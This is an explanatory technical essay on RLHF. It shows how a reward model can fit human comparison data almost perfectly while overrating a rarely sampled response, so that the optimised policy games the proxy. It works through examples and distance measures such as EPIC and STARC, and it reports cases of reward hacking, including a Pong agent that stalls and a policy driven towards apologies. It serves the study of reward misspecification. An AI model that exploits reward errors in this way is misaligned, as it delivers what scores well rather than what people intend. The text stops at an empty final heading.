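# Reward changes that fit the training data but alter the optimal policy

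## Reward models, training data and optimal policies

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a computer system towards a goal that nobody can write down as a formula. People compare examples of the system's behaviour, a second system called the reward model learns from these comparisons to score any behaviour, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the first system until it scores highly. The reward model stands in for the true reward, the function that would score behaviour exactly as the designers intend. The two functions can agree almost perfectly on the behaviour that people compared and still rank different behaviours highest, because the behaviour that the reward model scores highest may hardly ever have come up in the comparisons.

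Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used reinforcement learning from human feedback to train agents on Atari games and simulated robots in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Developers later applied the method to language models, and ChatGPT made it famous. It is now part of what developers call post-training. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) places it alongside fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can verify.

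### From comparisons to a policy

A policy π assigns a probability to each action available in a situation. For a language model, the situation is a prompt x, the action is a response y, and π(y | x) is the probability that the model produces y given x. RLHF starts from a policy that already answers prompts reasonably well, called the reference policy, which is normally a pretrained model fine-tuned on demonstrations.

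The developers first sample responses from the reference policy and ask people which ones are better. To train OpenAI's InstructGPT models, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*) showed each labeler four to nine responses to the same prompt and asked for a ranking. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, so each prompt yielded between 6 and 36. The data set covered about 33,000 prompts. Most of the responses came from the fine-tuned starting models, so the data distribution, meaning the probability of each behaviour in the reward model's training data, was close to that of the reference policy.

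Next comes the reward model. The usual link between comparisons and rewards is the Bradley–Terry formula of 1952, a relative of the Elo ratings in chess. It assumes that every response has a hidden score r(x, y), and that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(y₁ beats y₀) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₀)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

Equal scores give an even chance, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The reward model is typically a language model whose last layer outputs a single number. Training adjusts its parameters to minimise the average of

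−log σ(r(x, winner) − r(x, loser))

over the recorded comparisons. Since this is an average over the data, a response that the reference policy almost never produces has almost no influence on it. Adding the same constant to every score changes nothing either, so Ouyang and colleagues fixed the constant by giving the labelers' demonstrations a mean score of 0.

They also checked how well such a model predicts people's preferences by training reward models on four groups of labelers and testing them on a fifth. The models picked the response preferred by the new labelers 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for labelers in the training groups. Labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so there was little room for improvement. But the responses in the test came from the same source as those in training, so the test doesn't measure accuracy on answers that the starting models would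 rarely have written.

The last step holds the reward model fixed and changes the policy. The InstructGPT team used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that samples responses from the current policy, scores them, and makes those that scored better than expected more likely. The objective usually includes a KL penalty for diverging from the reference policy. The team used 31,000 prompts without human labels for this step, and the reward model, rather than people, scored the responses.

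### Regret with one prompt and four responses

With a single prompt, the expected reward of a policy is

J(π) = Σ π(y | x) · r(x, y),

summed over all responses. An optimal policy is one with the highest J under a given reward function. If there is no KL penalty, it simply puts all its probability on the response with the highest reward. Regret is the true reward lost by following some policy instead of the best available one: J of the best policy minus J of the policy in hand, both computed with the true reward.

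Suppose a prompt has only four possible responses.

| Response | Reference probability | True reward | Altered reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.600 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| B | 0.100 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| C | 0.299 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| D | 0.001 | 0 | 1 |

The reference policy has an expected true reward of 0.5997. The optimal policy always answers B and has an expected true reward of 0.9, so the reference policy's regret is about 0.3, which is the most that optimisation could gain.

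The altered reward equals the true reward except on D, a rarely sampled behaviour, where it is 1 instead of 0. This change moves the optimal policy from B to D. The new policy earns the maximum reward of 1 under the altered reward but 0 under the true reward. Its regret is 0.9, three times that of the unoptimised policy.

The two reward functions are hard to tell apart on the data. They differ by 1 on D, which has probability 0.001, so the mean absolute error and the mean squared error are both 0.001. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) presents a theory of choosing among sampled responses that measures a reward model's quality by its mean squared error over responses from the reference policy. The altered reward looks very accurate by that measure.

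A test on human comparisons would do little better at exposing it. If people choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula with the true reward, they prefer D to A 33% of the time, but the altered reward predicts 57%. This large error barely affects overall accuracy because so few pairs contain D. Over all pairs of different responses, the altered reward predicts the winner only about a tenth of a percentage point less often than the true reward does. That gap is smaller than the 0.4-point margin of error on the 72.4% accuracy figure for InstructGPT. A smaller data set may not contain D at all. In 500 comparisons there are 1,000 sampled responses, and the chance that none of them is D is 0.999 to the power 1,000, or 37%.

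### Sequential decisions

A game or a walking robot needs a few more definitions. At each step t the system is in a state s, takes an action a and receives a reward r(s, a), and its policy gives the probabilities of actions in each state. What counts is the return, the sum of rewards along the way, in which a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 shrinks the later terms:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away is discounted to about 35% of its value. J(π) is now the average return, and the definition of regret is unchanged.

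The counterpart of a response's probability is the state-action visitation, the discounted share of time that a policy spends taking action a in state s:

d(s, a) = (1 − γ) · Σ γ^t · P(state s and action a at step t),

with the sum running over all steps. For γ below 1 and an endless run, the factor 1 − γ makes the visitations add up to 1. Expected return then becomes

J(π) = 1/(1 − γ) · Σ d(s, a) · r(s, a),

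which has the same shape as the formula for one prompt. A reward error on some state and action shows up in the data in proportion to how often the data-collecting policy went there, and it tempts the optimiser in proportion to how often a new policy could go there. The one real complication is that a policy cannot choose its visitations freely. It has to reach a state before it can act in it, and the environment may make that slow or impossible.

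The Bradley–Terry formula applies to video clips with little change. Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare clips one to two seconds long, and scored each clip by summing its predicted rewards without discounting.

Text generation can be described as a single action or as a sequence of actions. The InstructGPT team treated a whole response as one action, after which the episode ends. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat each token (a word or fragment of a word) as an action and the text so far as the state, with a return that depends only on the finished string. Both descriptions give a policy the same expected reward if γ = 1, the value Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* to train models to summarise Reddit posts. The normalised visitation formula doesn't work at γ = 1, but responses are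 finite, so a plain count of visits can replace it.

### Why optimisation leaves the data behind

A policy can score higher than the reference policy only by changing the probabilities of responses. Optimisation shifts probability towards the responses with the highest reward scores, whether those responses are good or their scores are wrong. In the example, D made up one in a thousand responses in the data, but the optimised policy produces it every time. The weight of the error in D's score therefore rises from 0.001 when the developers check the reward model to 1 when they use the policy.

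Such shifts are easy when responses are long, because a response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Multiplying the probability of each token in a 100-token response by 1.1 makes the response nearly 14,000 times as likely.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), like several other recent texts, treats this as a problem of generalisation. It defines a reward-model generalisation gap, the difference between how well the model predicts preferences on the training distribution and how well it predicts them on the optimised policy's distribution. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that more data from the reference policy need not close this gap. Even with unlimited comparisons, training finds the parameters that fit best on the reference policy's responses. After some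 optimisation, the useful parameters are those that fit best on the current policy's responses, and these are generally different. The argument assumes that no setting of the parameters reproduces the human reward exactly. If one did, it would fit best on both distributions, and training on unlimited data that included every response would find it. Enough comparisons would also reveal that D is bad in the four-response example. The altered reward therefore represents an error that can remain when the data or the model is limited, but that some kinds of training would correct.

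Ackermann and colleagues show the effect in a toy problem with a two-dimensional action and a very small neural network as the reward model. The network ranked the starting policy's actions accurately, but its accuracy fell quickly as the policy changed, and the true reward rose at first and then declined. They propose refitting the reward model on the old comparisons, giving more weight to responses that the current policy is more likely to produce. On a summarisation task, with a larger reward model used in place of a human judge, this raised the win rate against reference summaries from 59.6% to 71.7% in a single run. This result supports their diagnosis less strongly than it appears to, because moving the anchor of the KL penalty to a more recent policy, with the original reward model unchanged, already reached 67.5%.

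Older experiments support this. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start of training, their Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points without ever scoring, which produced endless identical volleys. They attributed this to changes in which states the agent visited during training, which meant that the reward model captured only part of the true reward and the agent maximised that part. Stiennon and colleagues varied how strongly they optimised against one of their early reward models. Mild optimisation improved the summaries, but under strong optimisation the model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences.

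A policy that moves outside the reward model's training data does not always end up with bad results. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) used a language-model judge to reward a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on questions with known answers. Over 100 training steps and 25,600 sampled answers, the judge's average score stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true accuracy, and there was no sign that the policy had found answers the judge overrated. Training may have put little optimization pressure on the judge, because in 57% of the groups of eight answers, all were right or all were wrong, and those groups gave the policy almost nothing to learn from.

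Developers can also collect fresh comparisons as the policy changes. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), production systems rarely run the pipeline just once, and instead keep updating both the preference data and the reward models. This brings the data closer to the current policy, but each round of optimisation can move the policy beyond the latest data again.

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a failure that looks much like response D. A reward model had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies, optimisation drove the policy towards apologising, and the training run collapsed. Whether this was the same kind of error depends on how rare such apologies were in the comparisons and how far the reward model overrated them there. If they were common and badly overrated, an ordinary accuracy test could have caught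 the fault. The troubling errors are those that such a test misses. The questions are then which changes to a reward function barely affect its fit to the data but still replace the optimal policy with a worse one, how large those changes have to be, and whether trained reward models contain them.

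## How closeness between reward functions is measured

Two reward functions can assign completely different values and still make the same policy optimal. The altered reward in the four-response example matches the true reward almost everywhere but makes a bad policy optimal. Measuring closeness therefore requires deciding which differences to ignore.

### Changes that leave the optimal policy alone

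Multiplying every reward by a positive constant c multiplies J(π) by c for every policy, so the ranking of policies stays the same. With a KL penalty, the ranking can change, because doubling the reward has the same effect on the optimal policy as halving the weight of the penalty. Adding a term f(x) that depends only on the prompt x to the reward r(x, y) raises the expected reward of every policy by the average of f, so the ranking stays the same with or without a KL penalty.

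Sequential tasks allow a third kind of harmless change, potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999. Give every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and let the reward R(s, a, s′) depend on the next state s′ as well as on s and a. The shaped reward is

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over the first T steps the discounted extra terms add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀),

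because each step subtracts the potential that the step before it added. For γ below 1 and bounded potentials, the term γ^T Φ(s_T) shrinks to zero as the run continues. That leaves −Φ(s₀), and no policy can influence the state in which it starts. A designer can use this to pay a robot arm for approaching its target, and so speed up learning, without changing which policy is best.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) note in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* that adding a constant c at every step is a special case of potential shaping, with Φ = c/(γ − 1) in every state. They also report a converse from the 1999 paper, that any additive change other than potential shaping will replace all the optimal policies with different ones for some reward function and some environment.

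Scaling the reward, adding a constant to it, and shaping it all preserve the ranking of all policies. A designer who cares only about the optimal policy can tolerate far more changes. In the four-response example, B stays optimal if C's reward falls from 0.3 to −5 or A's rises from 0.7 to 0.89.

### What unlimited data can identify

Some differences between reward functions never show up in the data, however much of it there is, so the reward function is only partially identifiable. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) worked out how much each common type of data leaves undetermined about the reward function.

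If people choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula, how often they prefer one behaviour to another determines the size of the difference in reward as well as its sign. Unlimited comparisons between stretches of behaviour of any length determine the reward of every possible step exactly. Comparisons between complete runs leave undetermined any potential shaping in which every starting state has the same potential, as well as the rewards of steps that no policy can reach. Comparisons between responses to the same prompt leave a constant undetermined for each prompt. None of these ambiguities affects which policy is optimal.

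The result depends on people making mistakes in exactly the way the formula assumes. If they always picked the better behaviour, the data would show only how the behaviours rank. For example, rewards of 1, 0.6 and 0 for a good, a middling and a bad outcome produce the same error-free comparisons as rewards of 1, 0.4 and 0. But an action with an equal chance of the good or the bad outcome is worth 0.5, which is less than the middling outcome under the first set of rewards and more under the second. The two sets can therefore make different policies optimal when outcomes depend on chance.

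Demonstrations reveal less. Someone who always answers B shows that B is best, which rules out the altered reward, but does not show whether D is slightly or disastrously worse. More generally, an optimal demonstrator's policy is consistent with every reward function that has the same optimal actions. If the demonstrator makes mistakes, but makes them exponentially less often the more reward a mistake loses, the policy determines the reward function up to potential shaping and what Skalse and colleagues call S′-redistribution. S′-redistribution moves reward between the possible next states of an action while keeping the action's average reward the same.

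Real demonstrators follow neither model exactly. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that most methods assume exponential discounting, while behavioural research suggests that people discount hyperbolically. A learner with the wrong model of the demonstrator can draw wrong conclusions even from unlimited data.

In a fixed environment, most of the remaining ambiguity is harmless if the goal is only an optimal policy, but it can become harmful when the environment changes. S′-redistribution depends on the probabilities of the next states, so a reward change that cancels out in the training environment may not cancel out in another. Skalse and colleagues prove that if S′-redistribution leaves a type of data unchanged, that data does not constrain the average reward of any action whose consequences differ in the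 new environment. The result requires rewards that depend on the next state.

The error on D is a different problem because enough comparisons would reveal it. Developers with limited data need another way to tell how far a reward model is from the true reward.

### Errors measured on the data

Here r* is the true reward and r̂ is the reward function under test. The mean absolute error is the average absolute value of r̂(y) − r*(y) over responses y from the data distribution, and the mean squared error is the average of its square. The largest error is the maximum absolute value of this difference on any response, however rare. The comparison loss is what reward-model training minimises.

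*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) proposes pairwise error, which is an average score over pairs of responses drawn independently from the reference policy. A pair scores 1 if r̂ and r* rank the two responses in opposite orders, ½ if exactly one of the functions gives them equal reward, and 0 otherwise.

The table gives these measures for the altered reward and, for comparison, for twice the true reward, under which B is still optimal. The comparison loss is calculated assuming that people choose by the Bradley–Terry formula with the true reward. The true reward then has a loss of 0.683, and the table shows how far each reward's loss exceeds that.

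| Measure | Altered reward | True reward doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | 0.001 | 0.600 |
| Mean squared error | 0.001 | 0.402 |
| Largest error | 1 | 0.9 |
| Excess comparison loss | 0.00024 | 0.0096 |
| Pairwise error | 0.002 | 0 |
| Regret of its optimal policy | 0.9 | 0 |

The harmless change is 400 times as large as the harmful one in mean squared error and 40 times as large in excess comparison loss. The harmful change is larger in pairwise error, but its error of 0.002 looks negligible. About 0.2% of sampled pairs include D. The altered reward misranks nearly all of these pairs and no others, so its ranking accuracy is 99.8%.

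The largest error is the only measure in the table that captures the full size of D, and it also gives a guarantee. If r̂ is never off by more than ε, the response it scores highest is at most 2ε worse than the best one, because r̂ can overrate the former by at most ε and underrate the latter by at most ε. But no sample can establish that the largest error is small, because the response with the largest error may be missing from it.

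Sriraman and Block prefer pairwise error to mean squared error for two reasons. First, a measure of quality should not change when all the scores are doubled, because a system that draws several responses and returns the one with the highest score would still return the same response. Second, developers train and evaluate reward models on comparisons and almost never observe a numerical reward. They even doubt that a true numerical reward means anything beyond how it ranks responses.

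The first reason is convincing. The second fits evaluation better than training. Ranking accuracy on a test set is essentially one minus the pairwise error, apart from ties and human mistakes, but the comparison loss used in training depends on the size of the reward gaps. In the table, doubling the true reward raises the comparison loss while the pairwise error stays at zero.

Sriraman and Block show that a small pairwise error does not bound the loss in expected true reward, because pairwise error ignores the size of reward differences. In the four-response example, if D's true reward were −100 instead of 0, the altered reward would misrank the same pairs, so the pairwise error would still be 0.002. But the regret of always answering D would rise from 0.9 to 100.9, and the mean squared error would rise from 0.001 to about 10.2. Huang and colleagues obtained guarantees about expected true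 reward from a small mean squared error, but only relative to policies reasonably close to the reference policy.

Sriraman and Block respond that expected reward is often the wrong goal. They instead judge a policy by its win rate, the chance that its response beats one from the reference policy, with ties counting half. The altered reward still does badly by this measure, since always answering B has a true win rate of 95% and always answering D has one of 0.05%. Their guarantees for win rate, like those for expected reward, need some limit on how far the policy moves from the reference policy.

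### Distances that ignore harmless changes

A more ambitious approach is to define a distance that ignores harmless changes, so that two equivalent reward functions are at distance zero. Raw numerical differences are a poor starting point for such a measure. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) points out that when ε is tiny, ε·R and −ε·R are almost identical numerically but rank policies in opposite orders.

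One way to evaluate a learned reward is to train a policy on it and see how well the policy does. Gleave and colleagues object that a bad result may be the fault of the training algorithm, and that a good one may be luck. If a user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B, the trained agent will still go to A, as the user wants. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent will go to C, the user's least preferred state.

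Their alternative is a distance called EPIC, for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. It first removes potential shaping by replacing R with

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where E is an average over states S and S′ and an action A, all drawn independently. Shaping with Φ adds γΦ(s′) to the first term and takes away the same amount through the average of γR(s′, A, S′). The −Φ(s) in the first term cancels against −R(s, A, S′) in the same way, and the constants that remain cancel too. EPIC then takes the correlation ρ between the two converted rewards and computes √((1 − ρ)/2), which removes scale. The result is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for exactly opposite ones.

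The correlation needs a distribution over steps, which Gleave and colleagues call the coverage distribution, and this choice strongly affects the distance. With one prompt and one answer there is no shaping to remove, so EPIC reduces to its correlation step. The distance between the true and the altered reward is 0.08 when the responses are weighted by their reference probabilities, but 0.70 when all four get equal weight. Two uncorrelated rewards have a distance of 0.71.

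EPIC does come with a bound on regret. Let K be a number large enough that K times the coverage distribution is at least as large as the probability of every step, at every time, under both optimal policies. The regret of using R_B's optimal policy when R_A is the true reward is then at most

16 · K · ‖R_A‖₂ · D(R_A, R_B) / (1 − γ),

where ‖R_A‖₂ measures the overall size of the rewards and D is the EPIC distance. The altered reward's optimal policy produces D a thousand times as often as the reference policy, so K is at least 1,000 and the distance of 0.08 guarantees nothing. The bound is informative only if the coverage distribution already includes what the optimised policies will do. Gleave and colleagues recommend broad coverage for this reason, and used policies that act at random to get it.

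Broad coverage causes problems with learned rewards. EPIC draws the next state independently of the current one, so it can evaluate a reward model on transitions unlike any it was trained on, such as a home robot teleporting across a room. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) proposes a variant, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), which removes the same changes as EPIC but takes the next states from a model of the environment. DARD also needs a broad distribution over actions and a coverage distribution for the final correlation.

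Wulfe and colleagues compared the distances on a simulated robot arm. A policy trained on the true reward earned 82.4 on average, compared with 82.3 for one trained on a reward model fitted directly to numerical rewards and 32.8 for one trained on a model fitted to comparisons. On steps from a randomly acting policy, EPIC wrongly placed the comparison-trained model closer to the true reward, at 0.165 against 0.182. DARD correctly placed it farther away, at 0.064 against 0.050. That gap is small given the difference in performance, so DARD may be better at ranking reward models than at predicting how poorly a policy trained on a bad one will perform. They also found DARD unreliable where neighbouring steps all have nearly the same reward, because noise in the model then dominates, and they give no regret bound for it.

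STARC, short for Standardised Reward Comparison, is a family of distances that removes S′-redistribution as well as shaping and scale. One version picks a fixed policy π, such as acting at random, and computes V(s), the expected return from state s under π. It replaces the reward of a step with

E[R(s, a, S′) + γV(S′)] − V(s),

averaging over the environment's next states S′. This is how much better action a is than what π does on average. STARC then divides by the overall size of these numbers and measures the distance between the results. It needs access to the environment, or at least samples from it, but no data distribution for the rewards.

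A STARC distance is zero exactly when two reward functions rank all policies in the same order. Skalse and colleagues also prove a regret bound for environments with finitely many states and actions. If R₂ rates policy π₂ at least as high as π₁, then

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d(R₁, R₂),

where J₁ is expected return under R₁, the maximum and minimum run over all policies, and the constant U does not depend on the rewards. The bound covers every pair of policies, and so also a training run that stops before it reaches an optimum. A matching lower bound guarantees that whenever the distance is large, some such switch of policies really does lose a corresponding share of the possible return. No EPIC distance gives an upper bound of this form. Its bound scales with ‖R_A‖₂, which can be huge even when the best and worst policies earn nearly the same, for example because of large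 rewards on impossible steps.

The STARC distance between the true and the altered reward is 1.39 when π acts randomly and the distance is Euclidean. The maximum is 2, and two unrelated rewards would be 1.41 apart. The calculation doesn't use the reference policy, so the distance reflects the error even though D is rare.

In tests on 49,152 pairs of random reward functions in small random environments, this version of STARC had a correlation of 0.856 with regret, compared with 0.778 for EPIC and 0.782 for DARD. Results were less encouraging in larger environments, where the distance has to be estimated from samples. On a simulated robot arm, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of 0.90 between the true reward and a shaped copy of it, although the real distance is 0. Their estimate for an exactly opposite reward was 1.71. The estimates ranked the two rewards correctly, but a developer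 could not have used the 0.90 to certify that the shaped copy was safe.

A more basic problem is that all three distances can be computed only if the true reward is known. Researchers know it in benchmarks because they wrote it themselves, but for human preferences they have only data. A small error on that data does not give a useful upper bound on the STARC distance.

### Hackable pairs of reward functions

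A distance measures degree, but one can also ask a yes-or-no question: could an improvement under one reward function ever be a deterioration under the other? Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two reward functions hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

One example is a cleaning robot with three rooms. The true rewards for cleaning the attic, bedroom and kitchen are 1, 1.5 and 2, and the robot receives 1 for each room. If the robot cannot randomize its choice of rooms, this pair of reward functions is unhackable, because whenever one set of rooms is worth more to the robot, it is also worth more to the owner. If the true reward for the kitchen is 3 instead, the pair is hackable, because the robot prefers cleaning the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 to the owner, to cleaning the kitchen alone,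 worth 3.

Even the safe version becomes hackable if the robot can choose at random. Always cleaning the attic, and the bedroom one time in ten, earns the robot 1.1 and gives the owner 1.15. Cleaning only the kitchen earns the robot less (1) but gives the owner more (2). More generally, Skalse and colleagues prove that if policies may randomise freely, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. Considering only nearly optimal policies doesn't change this. With a finite set of policies, however, unhackable pairs that rank policies differently always exist.

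Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, call this standard clearly too restrictive, and the four-response example supports them. Suppose A's reward rises from 0.7 to 0.71 and the other rewards stay the same. Under the new reward, always answering A scores 0.71, while answering B 67.5% of the time and C otherwise scores 0.705. Under the true reward, the mixture still scores 0.705 but always answering A scores only 0.7, so the pair is hackable. Yet B remains optimal, so optimising the new reward loses no true reward. The change to D is hackable in the same sense, but optimising that reward loses 0.9 of true reward.

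Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* that one cannot tell from hackability whether the resulting policy is beneficial or harmful, let alone catastrophic. Skalse and colleagues had already called their own definition of hackability arguably too strict, and suggested counting only reversals that reduce the true reward by more than some threshold.

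Regret gives a magnitude, but Marklund and colleagues also criticize it, because a policy can fall short of the best one and still do good. For example, always answering A has a regret of 0.2 but is better than the reference policy. They propose measuring harm relative to the baseline value, which is the value of what would happen if nobody deployed the system. The other end of their scale is the orthogonal value, the expected value of a simple course of events unrelated to human preferences. In their small grid-world example, the baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so a system that achieves 3.9 has removed half of the benefit people would have had without it.

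## Raising the reward of rarely sampled behaviour

The change to response D in the four-response example loses 0.9 of true reward and is hardly detectable in the data. The same method works for almost any true reward. Suppose the reference policy produces a bad response z with probability p, and let Δ be the gap between the true reward of the best response and that of z. If we raise the reward of z by h > Δ and leave every other reward unchanged, z has the highest reward, so the optimal policy always produces z and its regret is Δ.

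Since the two reward functions differ only on z, the mean absolute error is p·h and the mean squared error (MSE) is p·h². Only pairs that contain z can change order, so the pairwise error is below 2p. An error of h in the reward gap between two responses adds at most h²/8 to the expected comparison loss on that pair, so the average loss over all pairs rises by at most p·h²/4. For D, with p = 0.001 and h = 1, that limit is 0.00025, and the actual excess loss is 0.00024.

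The smallest change that alters the optimal policy sets h just above Δ. The MSE is then about p·Δ², so the regret is about √(MSE/p). For a given MSE, a response that is a hundred times rarer allows ten times as much regret.

The recipe also works on many prompts at once. If every prompt has a bad response with probability p or less, raising the reward of that one response per prompt can make it the highest-reward response to every prompt while keeping the average MSE at p·h² or less. Such responses are easy to find when the responses are texts. If a prompt has a million different bad responses, at least one has a probability of one in a million or less, because the probabilities can't add up to more than 1.

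A trained reward model that scores one response wrongly will probably score similar ones wrongly too, so an error is more likely to cover a whole class of responses, such as all those that contain an apology. The same arithmetic applies, with p as the total probability of the class, which can be far larger than the probability of any one response in it.

In a sequential task, the altered reward applies to an action in a particular state, and p becomes the share of time that the data-collecting policy spends taking that action there. The required h depends on how often a new policy can take that action there. Suppose the best policy never does so and a new policy spends a share q of its time on it. The change raises the new policy's return by q·h/(1 − γ), so the new policy's return exceeds the best policy's only if h exceeds (1 − γ)·Δ/q, where Δ is now the new policy's regret. For γ = 0.9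 and Δ = 1, h must exceed 0.2 if the new policy can spend half of its time on the action, and 10 if it can spend only 1%.

### Behaviour that never appears in the data

If p is zero, p·h and p·h² are zero however large h is, so even a perfect fit to unlimited data from the reference policy would not rule out the change. An exact zero is unusual because a language model normally gives every string some probability, but it can occur when the sampling procedure cuts off unlikely tokens.

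*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) shows how direct preference optimisation (DPO) can go wrong in this case. DPO fits the policy directly to the comparisons, without a separate reward model. The policy still implies a reward, which is β·log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt, where π_ref is the reference policy and β is the weight of the KL penalty.

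Their example has three responses, and the reference policy never produces the third. If a policy's implied reward is too low by a small amount, √MSE, on both of the first two, the policy gives each of them e^(−√MSE/β) times the probability that the best policy would, and the rest goes to the third. When √MSE and β are both 0.1, the third response gets 63% of the probability. The policy's value under the KL-penalised objective is minus infinity, although its implied reward is nearly right wherever there is data.

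The infinite loss comes entirely from the KL penalty, which is infinite for any policy that produces a response the reference policy never produces. If true rewards lie between 0 and 1, the expected true reward falls by at most 0.63. But the example also understates the problem, because comparisons between the first two responses determine only the ratio of their probabilities. A policy that gave the third response a probability of 99% would fit those comparisons equally well.

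Combining a KL penalty with a separate reward model whose scores are finite avoids this failure, because producing the third response would bring an infinite penalty and only a finite reward. Song and colleagues therefore propose adding a KL penalty to DPO, computed on the policy's own samples. On the Reddit summarisation task, with a 1.4-billion-parameter model, this reduced the KL divergence from 44.9 to 27.1 and raised the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, from 42.2% to 46.4%. The result fits their theory, but it doesn't show that responses missing from the data caused DPO's weaker performance.

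Data can also provide information about a response they don't contain, if the reward has a known structure. Song and colleagues give an example in which the reward is a weighted sum of two features, which are (1, 0) for the first response, (½, ½) for the second and (0, 1) for the third. Going from the first response to the second changes the features by as much as going from the second to the third, so comparisons of the first two determine the reward of the third. If the second is better than the first by 0.2, the third must be better than the second by 0.2. This kind of inference can identify an excellent response that nobody sampled. But if the true reward isn't linear in these features, the same inference can produce an altered reward of the kind described above.

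### Behaviour that appears rarely

For any fixed p above zero, enough comparisons would reveal the change, just as they would reveal D. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) restates the theorem behind this, which assumes Bradley–Terry choices, a fixed probability for each comparison, a separate adjustable score for each response, and comparisons that link all the responses together.

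The number of comparisons this requires depends on p. In the four-response example, about 21 comparisons between D and other responses would estimate D's score to within 0.9 (two standard errors). Only one sampled pair in 500 contains D, so developers would need about 10,500 comparisons for this single prompt. If D had a probability of one in a million, they would need more than 10 million.

Fitting can go wrong before the data reach that size. Zhu and colleagues consider three responses with true rewards of 1, 0 and 0, and a data set that compares the first with the second 1,000 times and the first with the third only once. The first response wins that single comparison with a probability of 73%. In the other 27% of cases, the third response wins, and the loss keeps falling as its fitted reward rises further above the first's, so the best fit makes the gap infinite. The optimal policy under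 the fitted reward then always produces the third response and has a regret of 1.

Zhu and colleagues turn the example into a theorem about data sets of any size n above 500. If each comparison has a 1/n chance of being the rare one, the fitted reward has at least a 9% chance of having an arbitrarily large expected comparison loss. This bound is roughly the product of the probability that the rare comparison occurs exactly once, about 37%, and the probability that the worse option wins it, 27%. More data don't help, because the chance that any given comparison is the rare one falls as n grows. They see this as a model of problems in which the number of samples is comparable to the number of things to be learned and the data cover some of them poorly.

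The enormous loss in the theorem depends on allowing infinite scores. If developers cap the gap between two scores at 5, the wrong score in the example with 1,001 comparisons adds only about 0.003 to the expected comparison loss. The optimal policy is as bad as before, but the fault would now be hard to detect by testing on new comparisons. Zhu and colleagues propose gradually replacing the recorded choices with the model's own predictions during training, so that pairs with few comparisons barely affect the scores. This prevents one chance result from deciding the policy, but the true value of the rare response remains unknown.

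Sharing features between actions doesn't remove the problem either. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) gives an earlier counterexample with four actions, where each action's reward is a weighted sum of known features. The true weights are −1 for the first feature and 0.1 for the second.

| Action | First feature | Second feature | True reward |
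|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.9 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |

Of n comparisons, n − 1 are between actions 1 and 2. These actions differ only in the second feature, so the comparisons determine its weight accurately. The weight of the first feature depends on a single comparison between actions 2 and 3. Action 3 is better by 1, but action 2 has a 27% chance of winning. If action 2 wins, the fit gives the first feature a positive weight, which makes action 1 or 2 look best. Choosing either one yields at least 1 less true reward than action 4.

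Zhu and colleagues conclude that the expected regret is at least 0.1 however large n is. Their proof multiplies the probability that action 2 wins (above 0.26), the probability that the other comparisons come out close to their expected results (at least 0.5), and a loss of 1. As n grows, the second probability approaches 1 and the expected regret approaches 0.27. They also limit the size of the weights, which keeps the scores finite. At n = 1,000, the wrong weight therefore adds only about 0.0006 to the expected comparison loss.

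The data in this example are good enough to find the best action. Actions 3 and 4 differ only in the well-measured second feature, so the comparisons show that action 4 is better than action 3. Ordinary fitting fails because it picks the action with the highest estimated score, however little evidence supports the scores of actions 1 and 2. Zhu and colleagues prove that the regret of a pessimistic fit, which lowers poorly supported scores, shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

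### The coverage coefficient

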